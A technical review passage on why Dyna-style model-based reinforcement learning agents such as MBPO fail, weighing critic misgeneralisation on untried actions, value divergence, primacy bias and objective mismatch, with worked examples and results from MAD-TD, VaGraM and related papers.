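A critic can go badly wrong even in an agent that has no model. Model-free agents often fail when they make many updates per real step, and MBPO makes 20 or more. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) traces much of this failure to the critic's estimates for actions the agent hasn't tried. The bootstrapped target for a stored transition uses the critic's estimate for the current policy's next action, which the agent may never have taken in that state. When it hasn't, nothing in the replay buffer corrects the estimate, and every further update spreads the error.

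If the value function is at fault, synthetic data carry a risk but can also help correct it, because the model can predict the results of actions the agent has not tried.

### Overfitting and misgeneralisation

Voelcker and colleagues distinguish this problem from overfitting. A critic overfits if its error is low on the transitions it trained on but higher on held-out transitions from the same distribution. For an agent with a replay buffer, the held-out transitions come from the same past policies as the training data and are set aside at random. They use "misgeneralisation" to mean high error on a different distribution, in this case old states combined with the current policy's actions.

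Held-out tests miss misgeneralisation in a critic, as they miss exploitable errors in a model, because the held-out data come from the same experience as the training data. If a robot has only ever taken short steps from a certain posture, neither stronger regularisation nor a larger held-out set adds information about the long step that its policy now favours.

Good coverage of states doesn't solve the problem either. A buffer may contain every state and action on the usual paths of both the old and the new policy, yet lack the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy visited. The agent still uses its value estimate for that state and action in its targets.

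### A two-action example

A very small critic shows how one untried action can ruin the value of an action the agent knows well. In state $x$, the agent can take action $a$ or action $b$. It has tried only $a$, which gives no reward and leads back to $x$. Action $b$ also gives no reward and ends the episode, so every true value is 0, but the agent has no data on $b$. The critic has a single weight $w$, with

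$$Q(x,a) = w \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(x,b) = 2w$$

If $w$ is positive, the policy prefers $b$. The target for the stored transition is then $0 + 0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$, which is $0.98w$ above the current estimate for $a$. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. One update between real steps makes the error about 10% larger, while 20 updates make it 6.5 times as large, and nothing in the data reduces it.

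The arithmetic is the same as in van Hasselt and colleagues' two-state example, except that the missing updates are for an action rather than a state. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) use a similar example, credited to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* to explain why on-policy data prevent the problem. An agent that follows its policy into a state whose estimated value is too high must continue from there, and later transitions lower the estimate. When a different policy collects the data, the agent may never make those transitions. In their words, "the promise is excused", and the estimate may stay too high.

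A model can supply the missing transition. If it correctly predicts that $b$ gives no reward and ends the episode, the target for $b$ is 0 and the error is $-2w$. The estimate for $b$ also changes twice as fast as $w$, so the update changes $w$ by $-4w$ times the step size. If synthetic transitions for $b$ make up a share $p$ of the batch, the average change in $w$ is proportional to

$$(1-p) \times 0.98\,w - p \times 4w$$

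This is negative when $p$ is above $0.98/4.98$, or about 20%, and $w$ then shrinks to 0.

The model doesn't need to be right to stop the divergence. Suppose it wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for $b$.

| Share of synthetic transitions | $w$ with a correct model | $w$ with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 25% | 0 | 1.89 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

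With a half share, the wrong model leads the critic to values of 0.66 for $a$ and 1.32 for $b$, which are too high but finite. Near the threshold, bootstrapping greatly amplifies the model's error.

Real experience with $b$ has the same effect as correct synthetic data, but more slowly. If the buffer already holds 1,000 transitions for $a$, the agent must try $b$ about 245 times before $w$ starts to fall. At 20 updates per step, the error can grow for 4,900 updates before then.

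### When training is stable

The general condition for a linear critic, one that multiplies fixed features by learned weights, uses the same reasoning. List every combination of state and action. Let the diagonal matrix $D_i$ record how often each one occurs in the data from past policy $i$, with later steps discounted. Let $P$ contain the probabilities of the next states, and let $\Pi_i$ and $\Pi$ contain the action probabilities of past policy $i$ and of the current policy. Training is stable if the matrix

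$$M = \sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P \Pi)$$

is positive definite, which means that $v^\top M v > 0$ for every vector $v$ other than zero. The $I$ stands for the estimates that the agent updates, and $\gamma P\Pi$ for the estimates in their targets. Voelcker and colleagues split the matrix in two:

$$M = \underbrace{\sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P \Pi_i)}_{\text{on-policy part}} + \underbrace{\gamma \sum_i D_i P\,(\Pi_i - \Pi)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

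The on-policy part combines each policy's data with that same policy's next actions, and it is always positive definite. The remainder is zero if the current policy acts exactly as the past ones did. Otherwise it can be negative, and the on-policy part is not guaranteed to be large enough to offset it.

In the two-action example, the relevant vector is $(1, 2)$, the critic's features for $a$ and $b$. Without synthetic data, the on-policy part contributes 0.01 and the remainder −0.99. The total, −0.98, is the negative of the earlier growth rate. Adding a share $p$ of transitions for $b$ raises the total to $4.98p - 0.98$, which again becomes positive when $p$ is about 20%.

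The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because good features may let the critic generalise correctly from tried actions to untried ones. The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because their features also change during training. It shows that a difference between policies can make training diverge, but only experiments can measure how often this happens.

### Primacy bias or diverging values

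Nikishin and colleagues had instead blamed the failure of heavy updating on primacy bias, the tendency to overfit early experience. In their most extreme test, SAC collected 100 transitions on a task where a four-legged robot has to run, then made 100,000 updates on them before returning to normal training. Almost a million transitions later, it still hadn't recovered from this "heavy priming".

On the same task, SAC with 9 updates per step performed poorly even though its data were adequate. A new agent that started with the failed agent's replay buffer improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. Periodic resets also restart the agent's networks and keep its replay buffer. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems.

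These experiments show that something had gone wrong in the networks, but not that it was overfitting. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the priming test on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. In the longest version, it trained on each transition about 25,600 times. The critic's values for those transitions rose to extreme levels, although with rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99 the true values can't be much above 100. An overfitted critic should at least have been accurate on the transitions it was trained on. More priming led to higher values and a longer delay before the agent started to learn, but many agents eventually recovered.

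To find the cause, Hussing and colleagues then penalised the policy during priming for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer, and the values diverged much less. They also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The usual one, Adam, scales each change by a running average of squared gradients. Switching to ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which lacks this scaling, removed almost all of the divergence in a version of the test with smoother activation functions. An optimiser with the scaling but no momentum made the divergence worse. Untried actions therefore seem to start the problem, and the optimiser amplifies it. Neither change is a practical cure, because the penalty restricts exploration and ordinary gradient descent can be extremely slow.

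Priming is an artificial worst case, but similar divergence appeared when SAC trained a humanoid to run with 32 updates per step. The divergence happened at arbitrary times, not only early in training, which is hard to explain by overfitting to early data. Nikishin and colleagues had also seen critics whose values diverged and stayed extreme for hundreds of thousands of steps until a reset. Resets would help whether the cause was primacy bias or value divergence, so their success doesn't favour primacy bias.

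### Keeping the values bounded

If diverging values are the problem, limiting them should work about as well as resets. Hussing and colleagues rescaled the output of the critic's last hidden layer to length 1, so that only the final layer determines how large the values can be. This one-line change eliminated the divergence in the priming test. Across 15 control tasks, the modified agent with 8 updates per step had about the same average return as a resetting agent with 32.

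The difference was larger on tasks with a simulated dog, which has many joints and is hard to control. SAC with resets did no better than a random policy on these tasks, while the normalised agent learned well with just one update per step. A reset can't help much if the agent never collects useful experience between resets.

Even with normalisation, average performance fell slightly when the agent made 32 updates per step instead of 8. Resetting only the policy recovered a meaningful part of this loss, and resetting the critic as well helped further. Hussing and colleagues therefore call divergence a major cause of failure, but not the only one.

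In the two-action example, normalisation rescales the features 1 and 2 to length 1. Both become 1, so the critic gives $a$ and $b$ the same value $w$. The target becomes $0.99w$, and $w$ shrinks to 0. But if $b$ carried a penalty of 10, the stored data would still drive both values to 0, so the critic would be stable but wrong about $b$. Real critics have hundreds of features, and rescaling preserves their relative sizes, so they can still assign different values to different actions. However, they still have no information about the results of untried actions.

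Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, proved a general stability result for layer normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input. With a single weight, the main step is short. Let $z$ be the feature of the action being updated and $z'$ the feature of the next action. The update pushes $w$ away from its correct value at a rate proportional to

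$$\gamma z z' - z^2$$

which is 0.98 when $z = 1$ and $z' = 2$. If normalisation keeps both features between −1 and 1, this rate can't exceed $\gamma^2/4$, or about 0.245, whichever policy collected the data. A penalty that shrinks the weight slightly faster than that guarantees stability. Gallici and colleagues show that the argument carries over to a neural network with a sufficiently wide layer, where the additional instability caused by nonlinearity also becomes negligible.

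Gallici and colleagues confirmed the result on Baird's counterexample, a 1995 problem designed to make such methods diverge. Most of the stabilising effect came from layer normalisation, which was enough without the penalty on all their other tasks. The theorem guarantees that the values converge, but they point out that the converged values may still be inaccurate.

Later critics use more normalisation. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) combined a large, strongly regularised critic with optimistic exploration. Its agent, BRO, was the first model-free agent to perform near-optimally on the dog and humanoid tasks, though it also relies on resets. *XQC* (2025) extends SAC with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread across the training batch. It also keeps the weights at a fixed length. *FlashSAC* (2026) uses a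 similar design for robots with many joints. It passes current and next actions through the critic in one batch, so that estimates and targets share statistics. According to the paper, more data and larger models speed up training but don't prevent the instability from bootstrapping.

Batch normalisation can itself work less well when the current policy's actions differ greatly from those in the buffer. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compares two ways of normalising the critic during policy updates, and links this mismatch in actions to a considerable drop in performance when the critic stayed in training mode.

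### What validation error measures

*Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for overfitting. They first tested whether heavy updating fails because it leads the agent to collect poor data. On a task in which a simulated fish swims to a target, they trained SAC on a recording of another agent's experience, adding the transitions in their original order. Performance still fell as the number of updates per step rose. It also fell when they shuffled the recording, which ruled out changes in the data over time as the main cause.

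Li and colleagues then measured the critic's error on held-out transitions, meaning the difference between its estimate and the bootstrapped target. They compared this validation error with other warning signs by using each to choose among agents trained with 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step. The table gives the average rank of the chosen agent's return, where 1 is best and a random choice would average 2.5.

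| Measure used to choose | Fish task | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap between the policy's actions and stored actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Difference between the critic's values and real returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Training error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Validation error | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Validation error was clearly the best guide on the fish task, where the others did little better than chance. Across all seven tasks, however, its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the ranks.

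Validation error was also useful for controlling training. Li and colleagues trained several agents with different kinds of regularisation on a shared buffer and usually let the one with the lowest validation error act. Across 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 out of 7, while the best fixed choice of regularisation had 3.60. Choosing by the value gap gave the worst average rank, 4.96. This is evidence that untried actions are not the whole explanation, although the value gap is a rough measure of that problem because it shows how much higher the critic rates the policy's actions than the stored ones, but not whether the higher rating is wrong.

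A high validation error doesn't prove overfitting either. Each held-out transition contains a stored state and action, but its target uses the current policy's next action, which may never have been tried. An error in that action's value therefore raises the validation error even if the critic hasn't memorised anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that untried actions may cause what looks like overfitting. They also normalised the critic's last layer in all of these tests, so the kind of extreme divergence that Hussing and colleagues found probably didn't cause the remaining failures.

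Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that small critics had higher validation errors when trained on larger batches, while large critics didn't. Ordinary overfitting would be worse in the larger networks, which can memorise more. To find the cause, they adapted the tandem experiments, training a second critic only to reproduce the first one's targets. When the first critic was small, the second had a high validation error whatever its own size, but even a small second critic could match a large critic's targets quite well. The errors therefore came from poor targets rather than memorisation. Fu and colleagues note that the targets depend on untried actions, but attribute their poor quality mainly to small networks that can't represent different situations separately.

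### Testing the critic on untried actions

Voelcker and colleagues separated the two kinds of error directly by resetting the simulator to chosen states, which an ordinary agent can't do. They trained an agent to make the simulated dog walk and held out 5% of its transitions. At regular intervals they returned the simulator to each held-out state, took the action the current policy would choose, and recorded what happened. They could then compare the critic's error on the training transitions, the held-out transitions, and the held-out states with the current policy's actions.

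The error was higher on held-out transitions than on training data, so there was some overfitting. It was higher still for the current policy's actions. This second gap is misgeneralisation, because only the action had changed. The critic overestimated values more when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per step instead of 1.

This agent already had the standard protections. It used TD3, a model-free algorithm similar to SAC but with a deterministic policy, and trained two critics and used the lower of their estimates. The network design also prevented extreme divergence, but early overestimates still took a long time to fade.

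### A small dose of synthetic data

MAD-TD (Model-Augmented Data for Temporal Difference learning) replaces 5% of each training batch with synthetic transitions. For each one, the current policy chooses an action in a stored state, and the model predicts the reward and the next state. With batches of 512 and the usual 8 updates per real step, this comes to about 205 synthetic examples per step, compared with MBPO's 4,864.

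The 5% share would be too small to correct the critic in the two-action example, whose two values are completely tied together. But MAD-TD's critic is a large network with normalised features, so a correction can work without having to outweigh as much unwanted generalisation.

When Voelcker and colleagues repeated the dog-walk test with synthetic data, the gap between held-out transitions and the current policy's actions closed, and the early overestimation disappeared. They then trained agents on all the dog tasks with 1, 8 and 16 updates per step. As the number of updates rose, returns stagnated or fell without synthetic data but rose or stayed about the same with it. The gains from more updates were small except on running, the hardest task.

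Both versions of the agent trained a model and used its learned state representation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the synthetic transitions on the critic. This makes it better evidence than a comparison between MAD-TD and a different agent.

Other kinds of extra data didn't produce the same effect. In one control, the synthetic transitions used random actions instead of the current policy's, and returns fell almost to the level of the agent without synthetic data. This strongly supports the diagnosis, though the model may also have been less accurate for random actions once the agent had learned to walk. SynthER, a method that generates additional transitions resembling the whole replay buffer, failed on most of the dog and humanoid tasks, and its values diverged wherever it failed. This is weaker evidence because SynthER also differs from MAD-TD in other ways.

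Model quality also mattered. Performance fell steadily as Voelcker and colleagues made the model's layers smaller than the standard 512 units. A model with 64 units still helped somewhat, but a much smaller one hurt performance. Raising the share of synthetic data above 5% did not significantly improve performance, and large shares reduced it. Voelcker and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had started to exploit the model.

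### Whether the agent still needs resets

If primacy bias were the main problem, resets should still help an agent that makes many updates per step, even when it also trains on synthetic data. Voelcker and colleagues added resets to MAD-TD and removed them from BRO. On the dog and humanoid tasks, resets barely improved MAD-TD, while BRO couldn't perform reliably without them.

MAD-TD learned faster than BRO and TD-MPC2 when each action lasted two time steps, and roughly matched them when each action lasted one. It also avoided the temporary collapse in performance that follows every reset, which would matter for a physical robot that can't safely go back to acting at random.

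The result counts against primacy bias on these tasks, but there are exceptions. MAD-TD normally uses its model to plan one step ahead when it acts. When Voelcker and colleagues turned this planning off on a wider set of tasks, resets still helped in some cases. BRO also did better than MAD-TD on some simple tasks. MAD-TD learned slowly where rewards were rare; an accurate critic doesn't help an agent find its first reward. Voelcker and colleagues leave open whether networks lose their ability to learn in other settings, such as when agents play games from images or can't keep all their past data.

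### Why a model might generalise better than a critic

The model has no data on the untried action either. Its predictions can help only if they are more accurate than the critic's, and it isn't obvious why they should be, since both are neural networks trained on the same buffer.

Voelcker and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that optimizing the policy steers it toward the critic's errors, while the model's errors arise independently of that optimization. They tested part of this argument on three humanoid tasks by looking for small changes to an action that would greatly change the critic's estimate of its value. The changes they found affected the estimate more in critics trained without synthetic data. The second reason is that critics diverge mostly at the start of training, when a slightly wrong value estimate is better than one that keeps growing.

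The first reason is only partly convincing, because a policy can also exploit the model's errors once the critic trains on the model's predictions. Keeping the share of synthetic data small limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) offer a more general explanation in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider deterministic tasks with known rewards and a known set of possible transition rules. An agent can use its data to rule out value functions directly, by keeping only those that satisfy the Bellman equation on every stored transition. Or it can first rule out the transition rules that conflict with the data, and then keep only the value functions that are optimal under the remaining rules. The researchers prove that the second method never leaves more candidates than the first, and sometimes leaves fewer. Its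 advantage comes entirely from regularities in how the environment works. If every combination of transitions is possible, as in a table, data about one action give no information about another, and the two methods are equivalent.

They illustrated this with mazes on a 3-by-3 grid, where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Every agent received all the transitions from one-wall mazes and varying amounts of data from two-wall mazes. They then checked whether most of 30 training runs led to the right move in every cell of a two-wall maze.

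| Data from the two-wall mazes | No model | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only moves from the cell furthest from the goal | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The second row is the problem of untried actions. The data contain only the correct move in each cell. In one cell of the new maze, the correct move is to the right, but in all the one-wall mazes moving up was better. The agent without a model wrongly applied that preference to the new maze. The model only had to learn that a move succeeds unless a wall is in the way, which is true in every maze. The best move depends on the whole layout, so its value is harder to generalise.

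Young and colleagues designed the mazes to have this kind of regularity, and the theorem assumes that the true transition rule is among the candidates. A robot's physics is also regular in many ways, since the same forces act in every posture, but small differences in how a foot meets the ground can have large effects. MAD-TD's results suggest that its model generalised well enough on the dog and humanoid tasks, but they don't guarantee that it would in a new environment.

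This diagnosis doesn't easily explain why MBPO fails. MBPO already trains its critic on the current policy's actions, with a far larger share of synthetic data than MAD-TD uses, so a shortage of such data can't be the reason. MAD-TD performs worse when the synthetic share is large, which suggests that the amount MBPO uses may itself be harmful. MBPO's critic may also remain wrong about the states where rollouts end. Researchers have tested more directly whether the critic is at fault by applying resets and layer normalisation to MBPO itself.

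## The case that the model is trained for the wrong target

A Dyna-style agent uses its model only to train its critic and policy, but it usually trains the model to predict the whole next state, including parts that don't affect the return. If a simulated robot carries a loose antenna, an error in the antenna's angle counts as much as an equal error in the knee's angle, although only the knee affects whether the robot falls. MBPO's likelihood loss divides each squared error by a variance that the network predicts, but this variance reflects how predictable a quantity is, regardless of its effect on the return.

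Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. Those who blame it for the failures of Dyna-style agents argue that a network of limited size, trained on limited data, predicts the knee less accurately because it must also predict the antenna.

### How weakly accuracy tracks return

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of HalfCheetah, they compared each model's likelihood with the return an agent earned using it. Models with higher likelihood on expert data tended to produce higher returns, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread across the whole state space. This is partly expected, because accurate predictions about states the agent never visits can't improve its return.

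"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" describes a deliberate search for a model that lowers the return without lowering the likelihood. The search started from a cart-pole model that earned a return of 176 and changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The return fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that an accurate model can lead to poor control, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model. The agent planned with its model and had no critic, so it wasn't Dyna-style.

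Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled which parts of the state a model got wrong. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Six of the 12 numbers in the state were relevant to the task, and the other six described things like a colour and wandering objects. They made models by adding noise to perfect predictions, and the agent planned with these models. Two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the one that had noise only on irrelevant numbers and 37% of the time with the one that had noise on relevant numbers too. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. The planner used exact values for the predicted states, so critic errors did not affect the results.

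### Measuring errors in value

An obvious remedy is to penalise errors by their effect on the value estimate. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called it "an overkill" to fit the full distribution of next states. Their loss compares expected values instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sup_{V\in\mathcal{V}}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(\hat s')]\,\right|^2\right]$$

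Here $p$ is the environment, $\hat p$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the stored data, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of value functions the agent might use. The agent doesn't know the right value function while it trains the model, so the supremum takes the worst one in the set. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty depends on the largest control-relevant mistake the model could cause.

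A model with a lower squared error can give the critic worse value targets. Suppose the state consists of a robot's speed $x$ and its antenna's angle $y$, and the true value is $V = 10x + 0.1y$. Model A predicts a speed that is 0.2 too high and gets the angle exactly right, so its squared error is 0.04. Model B predicts a speed that is 0.02 too high and an angle that is 0.5 too high, so its squared error is about 0.25. But A overestimates the value of the next state by $10 \times 0.2 = 2$, while B overestimates it by only $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$. Ordinary training would choose A, and the critic would learn from targets with errors eight times as large.

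In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) produced this kind of failure in a trained network. One dimension of their two-dimensional system varied a lot but had no effect on reward, while the other varied little and determined it. The network had to pass everything through a single neuron, so it couldn't represent both. When trained on squared error, it identified the better of two policies in only 4 of 20 runs, worse than guessing. When trained with a loss that rewarded correct rankings, it did so in every run, though in this test the loss used the policies' true values.

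A model with a value-aware loss of zero needn't resemble the environment. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues introduced the term value equivalence for models that produce the same Bellman updates as the environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions. If the value functions in the set are all constant, any model with the right rewards qualifies. Adding functions rules out more models, until only exact ones remain. MuZero, a game-playing agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019, applies a related idea by training its model to predict rewards and values instead of the next image.

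### Why the value-aware loss fails in practice

Finding the worst value function is hard when the critic is a neural network. In *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), Farahmand replaced it with the agent's current critic, updating the model and critic in turn. The loss then compares the critic's value for the observed next state with its value for the predicted one. But the predicted state may be far from any data, where the critic's estimate is highly unreliable, as it is for untried actions. The model can therefore reach a low loss by predicting an absurd state that happens to get about the same value from the critic as the observed one.

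Suppose a model C in the robot example predicts a speed that is 0.2 too high and an antenna angle that is 20 too low. Its value error is $2 - 2 = 0$, so the value-aware loss is zero. If the critic's next update raises the weight on the antenna from 0.1 to 0.2, the value error becomes $2 - 4 = -2$. The loss is then no longer zero, and the model must be trained further.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this on a simulated pendulum. A small neural network fitted the first value function well but diverged soon after the value function changed. It had learned to predict states the pendulum cannot reach. A linear model remained stable, so the network's flexibility was part of the problem.

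Their method, VaGraM, never asks the critic about a predicted state. It approximates the value near the observed next state $s'$ by a straight line:

$$V(\hat s') \approx V(s') + \nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s' - s')$$

The gradient $\nabla V(s')$ shows how sensitive the value is to each part of the state, and the critic computes it only at states in the data. Squaring the resulting value error would still allow errors in different dimensions to cancel, as in model C. VaGraM therefore squares each dimension's contribution before adding them up:

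$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VaGraM}} = \sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\right)^2 \left(\hat s'_{i,j} - s'_{i,j}\right)^2$$

Here $i$ indexes the stored transitions and $j$ the state dimensions. The loss is squared error with a separate weight for each dimension of each transition. If no weight is zero, the loss is zero only when every prediction equals the observed next state.

| Model | Error in $x$, $y$ | Squared error | Value-aware loss | VaGraM loss |
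|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.02, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.2, −20 | 400.04 | 0 | 8 |

The straight-line approximation requires predictions that are already fairly accurate. VaGraM also predicts a single next state, so it assumes that the environment has little randomness.

### VaGraM's experiments with MBPO

Voelcker and colleagues replaced the model loss in MBPO with VaGraM and ran both versions 16 times on Hopper. In one set of tests, they made the networks smaller than MBPO's usual four hidden layers of 200 units. In another, they added distracting state dimensions that had their own complicated dynamics but did not affect the robot or the reward. The normal return on Hopper is about 3,200.

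| Version of Hopper | MBPO with the usual loss | MBPO with VaGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size model | Normal | Normal |
| Two layers of 64 units | Couldn't balance even briefly | Almost normal |
| 5 distracting dimensions | Close to normal | Close to normal |
| 15 distracting dimensions | Much lower | Reduced, but clearly better |
| 20 distracting dimensions | Couldn't balance reliably | Couldn't balance reliably |

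With 20 distractors, the critic didn't have enough data to learn which dimensions mattered, so its gradients were no longer useful.

Part of VaGraM's advantage with small networks came from using deterministic models, whereas MBPO's models also predict a variance. When Voelcker and colleagues trained small deterministic models on ordinary squared error, they did better than MBPO's usual models but worse than VaGraM. VaGraM's weights clearly mattered when there were many distractors, because the deterministic models earned no significant return without them.

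On the other standard tasks, VaGraM matched MBPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but was unstable on Ant, where the critic's gradients varied sharply between states. Normalising the critic fixed the instability on Ant but worsened performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. These corrected results replace earlier ones affected by a bug. Training the model for the wrong target therefore does serious harm when the model can't fit everything, but a full-size model on Hopper gained nothing from a better target. This makes objective mismatch a weak explanation for failures on tasks with small states and no distractors.

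Amad and van der Schaar's results suggest that training for the wrong target can also harm large networks. They trained five types of network on recorded data from six control tasks and used them to choose the best of six policies. Adding the ranking loss reduced the average shortfall from the best policy's return from 4.08 to 1.88, although squared error rose by 17%. But the rankings used in training came from separately learned Q-functions, which often ranked the policies well on their own. The models may have improved by copying those rankings rather than by using their capacity better.

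They also adapted VaGraM to these tasks, and it ranked policies worse than ordinary likelihood training on all six. This isn't a fair test of the original method, because their version gives each transition a single weight and so can't weight the antenna and the knee differently. The likelihood results also use the best network type for each task.

### Value-aware losses for random outcomes

When the model is stochastic, a sampled value-aware loss can also favour a wrong model over a perfect one, a fault that Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A perfect model also predicts one or the other at random, and the average squared difference between the predicted and observed values is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 4 has an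 average squared difference of only 26, so training would choose it even though the true average value is 5.

Their correction samples several predictions from the model and subtracts the variance of their values from the loss. In the example, this variance is 25 for the perfect model and 0 for the other, so their losses become 25 and 26, and the perfect model now has the lower loss. A deterministic model could also get the average right by predicting a state with value 5. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic model with the right expected values always exists, although it may predict a state that could never come next.

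Because MuZero's loss also trains the critic, it pushes the values of different possible next states towards each other, even if one is a fall and the other a successful step. Correcting the variance doesn't fully solve this problem, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the critic separately with ordinary bootstrapped targets.

They tested the losses on seven dog and humanoid tasks, replacing half of the next states in each batch with the model's predictions. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. It also made less difference when the value-aware loss trained only the model. Farahmand's iterative loss, which had been unstable in earlier work, was stable when the model predicted a learned representation of the state. But on the humanoid tasks it achieved almost nothing without an additional loss for predicting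 the next representation.

Researchers have applied the same idea to language-model agents. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that training targets based on the agent's decisions worked better than predicting the next observation. *Model What Matters* (2026) selects which parts of an observation to predict.

### When the critic or the policy changes

A model tuned to the current critic can repeat the critic's mistakes. In the robot example, VaGraM weights errors in speed by 100 and errors in the antenna's angle by 0.01. Suppose the critic is wrong and the angle matters as much as the speed, because the antenna can catch on obstacles. Model B then overestimates the value by 5.2, while model A, which VaGraM rejected, still overestimates it by 2.

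The mistake can also sustain itself. If the critic gives the antenna little weight, the model learns to predict it badly. The synthetic data then contain little reliable information about the antenna, so the critic has trouble learning that it matters. This dependence had to be limited in the VaGraM experiments, so the critic started training on real data alone, and the synthetic share rose to 95% over the first 40,000 steps.

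Even a correct critic describes only the current policy. A robot learning to stand may need accurate predictions of its height, and once it starts to run it may need accurate predictions of its feet. The agent can retrain the model with new weights on the old data in the buffer, but until it does, the model is least accurate about what has just become important. A model trained on likelihood doesn't have this problem, because its target doesn't depend on the critic or policy. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes that a model's accuracy has to be judged relative to a stated set of policies and value functions.

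Some evidence points to poor transfer. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2024 analysis of MuZero found that its model was accurate on the trajectories it had trained on but generalised poorly to unseen policies. In Wang and colleagues' own gridworld, two models were each noisy on a different number that was irrelevant to the task, and both led to 97% success. When the task changed so that one of those numbers determined which of two goals was safe, success with the model that was noisy on that number fell to 82%.

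They also found it difficult to learn what matters. When they estimated the weights from a learned value function, about 40% of the total weight went to irrelevant numbers. Knowing the relevant numbers in advance didn't help either when they used this knowledge to train a model:

| Training loss | Error on relevant numbers | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers weighted equally | 0.076 | 75% |
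| More weight on relevant numbers | 0.020 | 35% |
| Relevant numbers only | 0.011 | 4% |
| More weight on key and door events | 0.043 | 79% |

The model trained only on relevant numbers had the lowest error on them but the worst result, because its rollouts drifted away from the states it had trained on. Weighting rare events did slightly better than equal weights, but the difference was within the experiment's uncertainty.

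Amad and van der Schaar got more encouraging results in a simulated cancer treatment task. Their model was also better for choosing among 11 policies it hadn't trained on, reducing the average shortfall from 96 to 49. Its loss kept an ordinary prediction term, which may have helped it transfer.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in Bayesian theory, one-step transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and optimise the policy, so predicting them isn't a wrong target in principle. It also describes some experiments in which extra model accuracy improved the policy less and less, which would limit the benefit of any better loss. Some target problems don't require a value-aware loss. For example, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the low reward predictions in MBPO to a mismatch in scale between the reward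 and state targets, which they corrected by normalising both.

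## Does synthetic data help or harm? MBPO on two benchmarks

Most of the evidence that MBPO learns faster than SAC comes from the simulated robots of one benchmark, OpenAI Gym. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil presented the first broad test of whether this success carries over to the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). Synthetic data helped on Gym, but on six or seven of their 15 DMC tasks MBPO never did better than a random policy, even though DMC has similar robots and runs on the same physics engine. In a follow-up published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, they trace most of these failures to what MBPO trains its model to predict.

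### The same agent on both benchmarks

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO and SAC six times on each of six Gym tasks and 15 DMC tasks, with the same settings on both benchmarks. They used one-step rollouts, so errors could not compound within a rollout. On Gym, their version learned as fast as the original MBPO with its longer rollouts, and it matched or beat SAC on every task. A faulty reimplementation therefore can't explain the DMC results.

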